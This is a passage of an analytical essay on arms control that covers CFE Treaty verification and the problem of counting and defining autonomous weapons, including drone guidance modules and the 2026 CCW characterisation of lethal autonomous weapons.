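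At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model, the owner had to send the other states a diagram of the weapon systems, a list of the parts it would remove, and photographs of each part in place and of the gap left by its removal. It then had to announce each certification at least 15 days ahead and give the aircraft's serial numbers. Inspectors could enter the cockpit and require the owner to take off the panels covering those gaps. The aircraft left the count only if no other state reported an ambiguity within 30 days of notice that the work was complete.

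The treaty had two rules for attack helicopters. Those designed mainly to fire guided weapons, such as the American Apache and the Soviet Mi-24, counted in every version, even with their weapons removed. The only exception was for up to 100 Mi-24s equipped for jobs such as reconnaissance and chemical sampling. Any above that number counted, whatever they carried.

Whether a multi-purpose helicopter such as the British Lynx counted depended on what was fitted to it. A country could turn a Lynx into an uncounted "combat support" helicopter by removing its mountings for guided weapons and the whole system for aiming them, including the wiring. The helicopter could keep its guns and unguided rockets. During certification, inspectors could ask to see any weapon component switched on, but the host could refuse. No other part of the procedure came as close to testing what a helicopter could do rather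 than which parts it had.

All of these conversions could be reversed with enough time and parts, and the treaty set no minimum time for restoration. It relied instead on repeated checks, because inspectors could look inside a converted trainer or helicopter again whenever they found one at a base they were visiting. A government that wanted to rearm 100 trainers would have had to rewire each one and risk discovery if an inspector removed a panel in the meantime. The check worked because inspectors could see where parts were missing, which they could not do with software that had only been switched off.

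### What inspectors could enter

Each country declared its equipment once a year, unit by unit, and gave each unit's coordinates to within about 300 metres. The treaty called each brigade, regiment, storage site or similar unit an "object of verification", and one declared site could contain several. Inspection quotas were percentages of a country's objects of verification, so a larger army had to accept more inspections.

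| Period | Share of units open to inspection |
|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% |
| Each of the next three years, while states made reductions | 10% |
| The following 120 days | 20% |
| Every year after that | 15% |

A country with 200 units would have received up to 30 inspections a year in the long run. If it hid extra tanks at one unit and inspectors chose units at random, they had a 15% chance of visiting that unit in a given year and about a 56% chance over five years. If it spread the tanks among ten units, inspectors had about an 81% chance of visiting at least one of them within a year. These figures assume that all 30 inspections went to different declared units and that inspectors would notice the surplus at any unit that had one. The second assumption is reasonable for tanks, which are large and fairly easy to count.

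A team of up to nine inspectors gave 36 hours' notice of its arrival without saying which site it would inspect. It named the site between one and 16 hours after reaching the country, and the host normally had to get it there within nine hours. At the site, the host gave the inspectors a diagram. They chose a unit within half an hour, and the host then told them how much equipment was present. If the numbers differed from the latest declaration, the host had to say where the missing items had gone or where the extra ones had come from. If the difference was more than 15%, the team could go to that place and check.

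Inspectors could enter any building that regularly housed treaty equipment. They could take photographs, unlike inspectors under New START, and at larger sites they could request up to an hour in a helicopter. But the host could keep them out of buildings whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide. It could also refuse to open any container that measured less than two metres in height, width, length or diameter. A tank cannot fit through such a door, so the rule protected offices and secret equipment without weakening verification much. A small attack drone would fit easily, and a long crate 1.9 metres wide could hold many of them. Copying this rule for drones would keep inspectors out of the places where violations were most likely.

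The treaty let countries request challenge inspections when they had suspicions about undeclared places. A team could name any area of up to 65 square kilometres and no more than 16 kilometres across, and the host had two hours to answer. In the long run, the number of challenge inspections each year could be up to 23% of the number of declared-site inspections, and each one used up part of the ordinary quota. If the host refused, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no equipment limited by the treaty. A refused request did not count against the quota, so the inspecting country could try elsewhere. The right was still much weaker than the right to visit a declared site, which the host could not refuse.

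### Destroying the surplus

The reduction rules for tanks were far more drastic than those for converted helicopters. Workers could cut the gun barrel within ten centimetres of the breech, weld or cut the breech, and slice sections from both sides of the hull. Alternatively, they could drop a heavy steel ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in three places and the turret in one. They could destroy a combat aircraft by cutting its fuselage into three pieces away from the joints. Each country could also turn a limited number of tanks into bulldozers, fire engines or other civilian vehicles after cutting away their weapons and armour. Other governments could send inspectors to watch reductions, and these visits did not count against inspection quotas.

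States had 40 months to complete their reductions. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, says they had destroyed 50,000 items by 1995. Later totals are higher. Watson (2020) gives more than 70,000 weapons systems and over 5,000 on-site inspections, and a paper from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) gives 72,000 items. The estimates broadly agree, and they show that governments can count, inspect and destroy conventional weapons on a very large scale. Most of these weapons were big machines that states had to destroy at declared sites.

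### Naval infantry, the flanks and the treaty's end

The first major dispute began before the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union had transferred army units to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and it argued that the treaty did not limit naval forces. At signature these forces held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The transfers changed which service owned the tanks but not the tanks themselves. The Soviet argument was weak on the treaty's wording, because Article III covered "all" tanks in the region except those in its list of exemptions, and the list did not mention naval forces.

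Although the treaty defined tanks precisely, the parties still disputed whose tanks counted, and the Western states put off ratification until the matter was settled. In June 1991 Moscow made a legally binding commitment to keep the naval equipment within its overall ceilings and to reduce its forces by an equal number of items. It met part of this obligation by promising to turn 753 MT-LBs into look-alikes. Its statement also treated up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces as internal security equipment, which left them outside the limits.

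The Soviet Union also avoided reductions by moving thousands of tanks and guns east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, before the treaty was signed. A country had to destroy only the surplus equipment that it had in the area at signature.

The flank dispute was about where equipment could be kept. Under the 1991 statement, the Soviet Union could have up to 1,850 tanks in active units on the flanks. After it broke up, six successor states had to share that allowance, and Russia, which went to war in Chechnya in late 1994, wanted more equipment in the North Caucasus. Russia exceeded the flank limits when they took full effect. In 1996 the parties removed some Russian regions from the flank zone and gave Russia until 1999 to comply with revised limits. Inspectors could count Russia's tanks well enough, but the limits had been written for a divided Europe and no longer matched the threats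 Russia cared about.

The treaty set ceilings for two groups of states, but one group had ceased to exist as an alliance and several of its members were joining the other. In a 1999 adaptation agreement, published by the OSCE, the parties noted that they had met the original ceilings. The agreement would have replaced the group limits with national and territorial ones, but NATO members refused to ratify it while Russia kept troops in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and left that November. In response, NATO members suspended the treaty during 2023 and 2024.

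SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, traces the withdrawal to the failed attempt to build a Europe-wide security order after the Cold War. That seems right, because the disputes that ended the treaty were about troops, borders and alliances and had little to do with how it defined a tank. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025) asks whether the treaty's methods could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine. Watson adds a technical reason for the wider decline of conventional arms control in Europe: its rules fail to cover new technologies.

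### Uncrewed vehicles under the 1990 definitions

The definition of a combat aircraft required wings and weapons but did not mention a pilot. The definition of a tank did not require a crew either, although the rule for unladen weight reflected an assumption that most vehicles would have one. Under the reduction protocol, a country could use up to 200 surplus combat aircraft as target drones, but each one counted until it was destroyed, so removing the pilot was not enough.

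Read literally, the definitions would have sorted uncrewed weapons mainly by size and equipment.

| Uncrewed weapon | Status under the 1990 wording |
|---|---|
| Winged drone that fires guided missiles | Combat aircraft, counted |
| Heavily armoured tracked vehicle of 20 tonnes with a 100 mm turret gun | Battle tank, counted |
| Tracked vehicle of 2 tonnes with a machine gun | Not limited: too light, and carries no infantry |
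| Small multi-rotor drone that drops unguided grenades | At most a combat support helicopter, declared but not limited |
| Winged drone that destroys itself on its target | Unclear: could be an aircraft or a munition |

Altmann is the best-known advocate of this reading. In *Arms control for armed uninhabited vehicles*, he argues that the treaty's definitions covered most armed uninhabited land and air vehicles in Europe, which made them subject to its limits and inspections. The treaty's wording supports this claim for large drones but much less so for small ones, and Altmann calls for additional prohibitions on small and very small armed vehicles.

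Others thought states still had to arrange for the CFE Treaty to cover drones. *Wege des völkerrechtlichen Umgangs mit Kampfdrohnen*, a German article by Mützenich and Bieger on drones in international law, sets out steps for including armed drones in the treaty. The type lists of 1990 contained only crewed aircraft, and governments would have found it easier to enforce limits on a drone if the lists had named it. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, raises the more practical objection that traditional counting can detect uncrewed weapons only if they have unique military features that their owners cannot alter.

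Even on Altmann's reading, the treaty would have counted a missile drone as one combat aircraft whether it was remotely piloted or autonomous. A limit of 6,800 aircraft would therefore have capped the number of large autonomous drones too, but only within a total that also included crewed fighters.

The Vienna Document, a companion to the CFE Treaty, sets no ceilings on weapons. First adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, it commits states to exchange information about their forces and to open some of their military activities to other states. Clingendael (2018), a Dutch research institute, classes it as politically binding, whereas the CFE Treaty was legally binding. Altmann noted in 2024 that the document was still valid. He suggests a similar exchange of photographs and technical data for remotely operated weapons, which would also include the size of each system. This would help inspectors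 recognise a type of drone and count how many a country had. Altmann does not expect any inspection before use to establish whether those drones could attack without an operator.

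## What a software update can and cannot change in a weapon

What an armed drone can do without an operator depends on its parts and the programs its computers run. An update can replace the programs but cannot add parts.

### Five functions of an attack

To attack something, a weapon or its crew must navigate to an area, search it, identify what is there, select a target and engage it. A computer can perform any of these functions if it has the right hardware and software.

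| Function | Hardware it needs | What software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Steering, plus a satellite receiver, camera or motion sensors | Following a route; matching the camera's view to stored terrain images |
| Search | A camera, thermal imager or radar with enough range, and enough battery or fuel to keep looking | A search pattern; picking out possible objects |
| Identify | A processor and memory that can analyse images in flight | A model trained to recognise particular objects |
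| Select | A data link if a human chooses; nothing extra if the computer does | A rule for choosing a target or waiting for approval |
| Engage | Steering and a warhead, or a weapon release that the computer can trigger | Guidance onto the target; the command to fire |

A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera feed through goggles, already has most of these parts, because a human pilot also needs a camera, steering and a warhead. It may lack a processor that can analyse images in flight. Definitions of autonomous weapons depend heavily on who or what selects the target, but a computer that can already identify objects needs no extra hardware to choose between them. A programmer can make the same drone wait for an operator's approval or attack the first object it recognises.

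Humans can also identify and select a target and leave the final engagement to software. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian strike near the village of Borysivka with a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. A separate surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in some warehouses. The navigator checked the camera image against a digital map, and the pilot locked the Bumblebee onto a building and flipped a switch. The drone then flew into the wall on its own. It lost its radio link on the way down, so the crew could not have called it back.

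### Guidance modules for existing drones

Jamming often cut the link between pilot and drone close to the target, which gave designers a strong reason to automate the end of the flight. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company founded in 2024 that makes no drones itself, spent much of that year testing Underdog, a small module that attaches to other manufacturers' drones. The pilot flies the drone almost to the target, marks the target on the screen and approves the attack. Underdog then steers the drone into the target.

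Underdog's first tests used stationary objects. After repeated updates it could chase moving ones. The distance over which it could control the attack reached 2,000 metres with the fifth version of the software, in the summer of 2025, up from 400. In a test that a New York Times reporter watched, an unarmed drone repeatedly dived at a moving car, and the pilot took back control just before impact. Conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds and no other traffic. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 modules.

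The longer range reduced human control even though the pilot still approved every target. At 25 metres per second, a plausible speed for such an attack, a drone covers 400 metres in 16 seconds and 2,000 metres in 80. In 80 seconds a bus could pull up beside the target, and if jamming had cut the link, the pilot could not intervene.

Another Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, makes a similar module called TFL-1. RBC-Ukraine puts its price at $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. Development took nearly two years, according to the company's chief executive, quoted in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone* reports that an early version handed control to an onboard computer for the last 500 metres of flight. In September 2025 the drone maker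 Vyriy announced that the module would be standard on its Vyriy-10, which Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* calls one of the most widely used drones at the front.

Once the module existed, adding it to another airframe went much faster. The Fourth Law and the drone manufacturer TAF Industries started a joint project in the spring of 2026, and by July Ukrainian forces could order the resulting drone, which has a range of 40 kilometres. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukrainian factories produce tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month.

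The TFL-1 module has three modes: manual tracking, AI targeting and an enhanced mode for armoured targets. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, which draws on company material, says the module can also receive updates over the air. A treaty would therefore have to deal with both a user switching the module's mode and its maker sending it new software without anyone touching the drone. On the Vyriy-10, the computer takes over only after someone has seen a target and locked onto it.

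The Fourth Law has built a module for interceptor drones that automates more of the attack. Technicians install it between a thermal camera and the flight controller or video transmitter, and it detects Russian Shahed-type attack drones in the thermal image by itself, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*. This is presumably easier than finding a truck among trees, because a hot engine stands out against a cold sky.

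### Drones that select the final target

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In December 2025 The New York Times reported that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, although some could identify targets at the end of a flight. Evidence of weapons with greater autonomy followed in 2026.

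The V2U, a Russian attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres, may be fully autonomous. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Ukrainian analysts found a computer able to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. In combat, V2Us appeared to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

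But Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes the V2U as having a two-way link over LTE, a mobile phone network standard. The two accounts may concern different versions. Bondar found that Russian developers often adapt a successful design to new roles by making small changes to the airframe and updating the software. If they did this with the V2U, the name is not enough to establish whether a particular drone can receive an operator's commands.

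The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, a winged drone called a Molniya exploded at a petrol station and killed three civilians. Investigators who examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas found video cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

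The drone's computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images it used to stay on course and the code for recognising targets. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to choose an object there, probably propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

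The account comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an obvious interest in it, but the physical evidence supports them. A drone with a camera and a computer but no antenna is hard to explain as a remotely piloted weapon, and reporters saw the computers in two other wrecks. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. This slightly overstates the drone's autonomy, because a human apparently chose the petrol station, though not the object to hit.

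This Molniya has much the same hardware as a drone with an Underdog module. Both have a camera, a processor and a connection to the steering. With Underdog a pilot marks the target, while in the Molniya a recognition program marked it. A government with thousands of Underdog drones might therefore be able to automate that step with a software update, if it had a recognition program that could run on the same processor. The New York Times similarly concluded that talented coders anywhere could copy and modify Ukrainian systems with human override.

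Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but autonomous guidance can also mean only that a drone navigates without satellite signals. Ukraine has been testing its own systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister.

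News reports often fail to distinguish autonomous navigation from autonomous targeting. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announced the world's first AI-controlled mission by an uncrewed ground vehicle, but the system the Ukrainian brigade tested was for navigation. A treaty that counted every vehicle able to drive itself would count supply robots along with weapons that select their own targets.

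### Fighters and uncrewed combat aircraft

Companies have also put autonomy software on much larger aircraft, though so far only in demonstrations. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew its Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an AI pilot made by the defence company Helsing. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) reports that Centaur took control of the aircraft, carried out complex manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the human pilot to fire.

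On the third flight, Centaur flew against a real Gripen D and used sensor data to track it. EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* reports that the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the data from command and control to see how Centaur performed. A human pilot sat in the cockpit throughout, and Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) calls the flights supervised. The software flew the aircraft and suggested when to shoot, but it did not fire.

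Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, said in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* that the team needed less than half a year to define the scenario, configure the software interfaces, train and test the agent, and take off. Helsing says Centaur can gain decades of simulated combat experience in as little as 24 hours. Even with training that quick, the project took months, and it relied on a fighter designed for rapid software changes.

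The US Air Force wants to make such changes routine. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters and owns a common software architecture for them. The architecture separates flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft stable and safe, from mission autonomy, which, according to DroneXL (2026), covers targeting logic, the choice of manoeuvres and the execution of tasks. Companies can replace the mission software without jeopardising the aircraft's flight certification.

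In February 2026 one of these aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, used mission software from two suppliers on a single flight. According to Anduril's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), the aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software switched on and carried out a series of test tasks. The aircraft also flew with Anduril's own software, Lattice. DefenseScoop reported that another aircraft in the programme, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, had flown with a third supplier's software earlier that month, and that a ground operator took part in the test.

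The swap happened in the air, but only after long preparation. Anduril had won its aircraft contract in 2024 and first flown the YFQ-44A in October 2025. Aircraft manufacturers are responsible for making the mission and flight software work together, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The Air Force expects later changes to go faster. It aims to deploy the best algorithms rapidly on any compliant aircraft, whoever wrote them, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*. If that works, an aircraft's targeting software could change several times between annual inspections, each time for legitimate reasons.

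### What code cannot supply

An update cannot give a weapon a sensor or a faster processor. A drone with only a daylight camera cannot search in the dark, however good its software. Recognition also has a limited range. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range of automatic recognition on Ukrainian drones had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

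Missing parts may be cheap to add. Suppose a state has 1,000 remotely operated drones, all with suitable cameras, but only 600 have a processor that could run autonomous attack software. One update could convert those 600. The other 400 would need modules, which at TFL-1's price would cost between $20,000 and $40,000. If each module took a technician half an hour to fit, ten technicians would finish in 20 working hours. The missing processors would delay breakout by those few days, plus the time to obtain the modules. Inspectors could also look for the added modules in those 400 drones.

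Larger weapons can have a stronger barrier to firing. A designer could wire an aircraft's weapon release so that only a pilot's switch could complete the circuit, which new software could not bypass. A drone that destroys itself on its target has no missile to release, so a comparable barrier would have to be in its fuse.

New software also needs testing, especially when it has to recognise targets. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that performance can fall sharply in conditions outside a model's training data. For example, a model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Developers can also tune a system so closely to its test site that it performs worse elsewhere, and such failures can be hard to notice before a war.

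An officer who integrates new technology for Ukraine's Khartia Brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. According to the CSIS report, recognition models continuously need new battlefield data as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Kryzhanivska cites analysts who think Russia began sending jet-powered drones in daytime, when they are less effective, partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

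Testing will probably slow a careful military more than a careless one. Bondar writes that Russia kept developing the V2U in combat despite the civilian casualties it caused. A treaty partner worried about breakout could not assume that a rival would wait for reliable software before installing it. The tests would also be harder to see than the missile flights on which SALT II relied. NORDA, for example, tested Underdog in a field with a van, a car and one small drone.

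A drone with no way to receive commands cannot be under remote control during its attack, and no software update can change that. Kallenborn regards the lack of any capacity for remote input as strong evidence that a recovered drone operated autonomously. A drone without an antenna may still have a link, because some drones in Ukraine receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. A drone without any link might also fly to fixed coordinates, as many older missiles do. That explanation is much less plausible for the Molniya, which has a camera and recognition software but no link.

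The presence of a communications link is much weaker evidence of how a drone operates than the absence of one. The Bumblebee had a link but completed its attack after losing it, and software could make a drone ignore its link altogether. An update can therefore turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one, but it cannot enable remote operation if the drone has no receiver.

### The launchers in Romania and Poland

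The United States and Russia have already argued over a weapon whose legal status depended partly on missing software. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and launchers for them. It did not ban sea-launched missiles. American warships use the Mk 41 launcher to fire both SM-3 interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which hit targets on the ground.

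The United States planned to put a land-based version of this system, called Aegis Ashore, in Romania and Poland, with 24 interceptors at each site. Russia objected that the launchers could also fire Tomahawks, which would make them banned launchers once they were based on land. In 2014 the Arms Control Association said it was unclear whether the United States would modify the launchers to remove that ability.

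American officials replied that the two systems only looked alike. Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* quotes one of them, Brian McKeon, as saying that Aegis Ashore lacked essential elements for launching a land-attack missile. The State Department repeated the argument in a December 2017 fact sheet, which DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces. According to the fact sheet, the sites lacked the software, fire control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch a Tomahawk. The department also said that the launcher shared some structural parts with the naval Mk 41 but was a different launcher, and had never contained or launched a banned missile.

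The United States had the better legal argument. The INF Treaty classified launchers by how their type had been tested, so a launcher was banned once its owner had used that type to launch a prohibited missile from the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* notes that no Mk 41 was used this way while the treaty was in force. Russia's foreign ministry nevertheless called the deployment a "gross violation", RFE/RL reported. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with the 9M729 cruise missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

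Sixteen days later, the US Defense Department fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 on San Nicolas Island, California. The missile hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometres, according to the official statement in DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019). The Federation of American Scientists thought the Pentagon had simply bolted the launcher to a semi-trailer, and saw no great engineering difficulty in combining an existing missile and launcher. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association predicted in The Moscow Times (2019) that Russia would claim vindication, although this was the first test of the combination.

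Within days of the U.S. missile test, President Putin argued that firing such missiles from Romania or Poland "only requires software tweaks", as reported in Associated Press' *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response* (2019). Robert Carver, a Pentagon spokesman, disagreed, and TribLive quotes him as saying that a conversion would take "industrial-level construction", with major new equipment as well as software changes. Experts consulted by the fact-checking site Polygraph.info had also expected the world to notice if the United States converted the defensive system there for offensive use.

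The test proved that a Mk 41 could fire a Tomahawk from land, as Russia had alleged for years, but it did not settle this disagreement. Engineers had given the Californian launcher whatever software and equipment it needed, so its success did not show how long the same work would take in Romania. The United States could have converted the sites almost overnight if Putin was right, but would have needed visible construction work if Carver was. Outsiders could not tell who was right without access to the sites.

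In *Putin orders Russia to respond to U.S. missile test*, Isachenkov (2019) quotes Putin asking about the two sites, "How would we know what they will deploy?" The Federation of American Scientists agreed that, without some transparency, Russia had only an American promise to rely on. It added that perhaps no amount of transparency would have satisfied Putin, who objected mainly to missile defences in Europe.

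In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections. Russia would let inspectors confirm that it had no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and would inspect the Aegis Ashore launchers in return. Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* describes this offer, which accompanied a Russian moratorium on deploying such missiles. Moscow later cancelled the moratorium.

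Russian inspectors in Romania could have looked for the fire control hardware and support equipment that a Tomahawk needs. If those parts were missing, Russia would have had good reason to expect a conversion to take time, even without trusting Washington's claims about software. To confirm that the software was missing too, the inspectors would have needed access to the computers of a working missile defence site, which the United States would have been very reluctant to grant. If an attack drone already has a camera and a suitable processor, there is no missing hardware to look for, so the owner's promise that the drone is not autonomous would rest on its software alone.

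## Defining an autonomous weapon in treaty language

Drafters of a numerical limit on autonomous weapons now have an agreed text to start from. On 4 September 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, in paragraph 25 of its report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Delegates call the description a "characterisation", partly to signal that it is provisional. They wrote it for rules on how armed forces may use these weapons, not for counting how many a country has.

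### The agreed wording

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the main sentence of paragraph 25.

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Covers a single drone, or a weapon linked to sensors and computers elsewhere |
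| "that is capable of" | Makes ability the test |
| "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Requires all three functions |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Requires the ability to kill |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Leaves out weapons that need an operator to perform one of the functions |

Three subparagraphs qualify this sentence. Under subparagraph (a), a system still meets the characterisation if people have only programmed a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Under subparagraph (b), a system that can kill remains covered even when used only to injure people or destroy objects. Subparagraph (c) lets states revise the characterisation later and include or exclude particular types of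 weapon.

Norway had wanted a broader text and called the requirement for all three functions a big concession, according to the United Nations (2026) automated transcript of the session's first morning. South Africa proposed narrowing the text further, to systems that can "positively" identify a target. Norway objected that this would leave out the weapons that should worry people most, those too crude to identify anything reliably.

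The phrase about loss of life came out of a long argument over whether the main sentence should mention lethality. The United States, Russia, India and Israel all wanted it to, and Russia suggested the words "causing death to a person". Norway replied that nobody could then classify a weapon until someone had fired it and seen the result. New Zealand said that any reference to lethality would have to refer to what a weapon could do, regardless of what happened in a particular attack (United Nations, 2026, afternoon transcript).

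The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, settled the point on the last day by reading out the understandings the group had worked from. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he explained that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. A weapon therefore has to be able to kill, whether or not it has done so.

He also recorded that the purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter. Israel had asked for the words "designed to", arguing that design shows how a weapon is meant to be used and that other CCW texts define weapons this way. India preferred the same words but did not insist on them. Switzerland warned that they would shift attention from what a system can do to what its maker says it is for, and Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". The CCW's protocol on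 incendiary weapons covers only those "primarily designed" to burn, and India acknowledged that this phrase had caused disputes.

Capability is also a better test than purpose for a counting rule. An inspector can at least try to find out what a drone can do, but its designer's intentions leave no physical trace. If the rule depended on purpose, a manufacturer could keep a drone out of the count by selling it as remotely operated, even if it shipped with recognition software.

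### Which parts belong to the weapon

Earlier drafts used different words for the link between a weapon and its supporting equipment. A text of November 2024 described an "integrated combination". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation feared that this would exclude systems whose parts work together but are not in one physical unit. By December 2025, the phrase in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was "functionally integrated combination". By June 2026, "functionally integrated" described the components rather than the combination.

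Few of the larger military powers were happy with that wording. Russia wanted to be sure it covered systems whose weapon and targeting equipment are in different places. Israel feared it was too broad and would cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely uses. The United States said the term did not work for it and offered a longer phrase. On the second morning, Germany suggested "operate together" as a simpler way to say the same thing, and several other delegations accepted it (United Nations, 2026).

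In den Bosch told the group that the new formula had the same meaning but avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, because "functional integration" implied that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work, while "operating together" may describe a much looser arrangement. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under functional integration the station is not part of the weapon.

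That matters most for networks. One sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest weapon may strike. In the next attack, different equipment may do each of these jobs. Sari concludes that the combination of equipment that counts as an autonomous weapon system can change and may not be identifiable in advance. Read literally, "capable" could even cover sensors and computers merely because they might contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to check the legality of equipment that is not a weapon.

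The chair's reply may satisfy a lawyer examining one attack after it has happened, because by then the lawyer can know which parts were used. To apply a treaty limit, states would need to know which parts belong to a system before any attack. Suppose a brigade has 500 attack drones, 20 unarmed surveillance drones and one server that matches targets to weapons. Because a system can contain "one or more weapons", the brigade could declare a single autonomous weapon system. A rival could count 500, or 520 if it thought the surveillance drones belonged to the weapon. A drafter could avoid most of this trouble by limiting weapons instead of systems and leaving shared sensors and servers out of the count. But the limit would then exclude a server able to turn all 500 drones into autonomous weapons.

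### Software that is switched off or not yet installed

A drone whose autonomous attack software is enabled clearly fits the main sentence of paragraph 25. Whether a drone in either of the other two software states fits depends on how a government reads "is capable of".

| Reading | Disabled software | Installable software | What the reading sweeps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable as now set | Outside | Outside | Only weapons with the software switched on |
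| Capable with what is on board | Inside | Outside | Every weapon carrying the software, whatever its setting |
| Capable with what the hardware could run | Inside | Inside | Most armed drones with a camera and a suitable processor |

A government that wanted a low count would choose the first reading. It could argue that a drone set to wait for an operator's command cannot attack without human intervention. This argument is weak because somebody has to switch on every autonomous weapon. France and Italy told the group that they understood the text to cover systems that select and engage targets once activated. If activation does not count as intervention, switching from one mode to another probably does not either. The chair's statement that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing" also supports counting disabled software.

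The text probably does not cover software that could be installed but has not been. A program that is not on board is not operating together with anything, and a drone that would need an update before it could choose a target is not yet capable of choosing one. However, the chair's recorded understandings do not rule out a wider reading that includes installable software, and a government worried about breakout would have good reason to press for it, since an update may take minutes. The wider reading would also count many weapons whose owners have never had autonomous attack software. India raised a related worry, telling the group that many of the technological components in question have more civilian than military uses, and asked for language protecting peaceful research.

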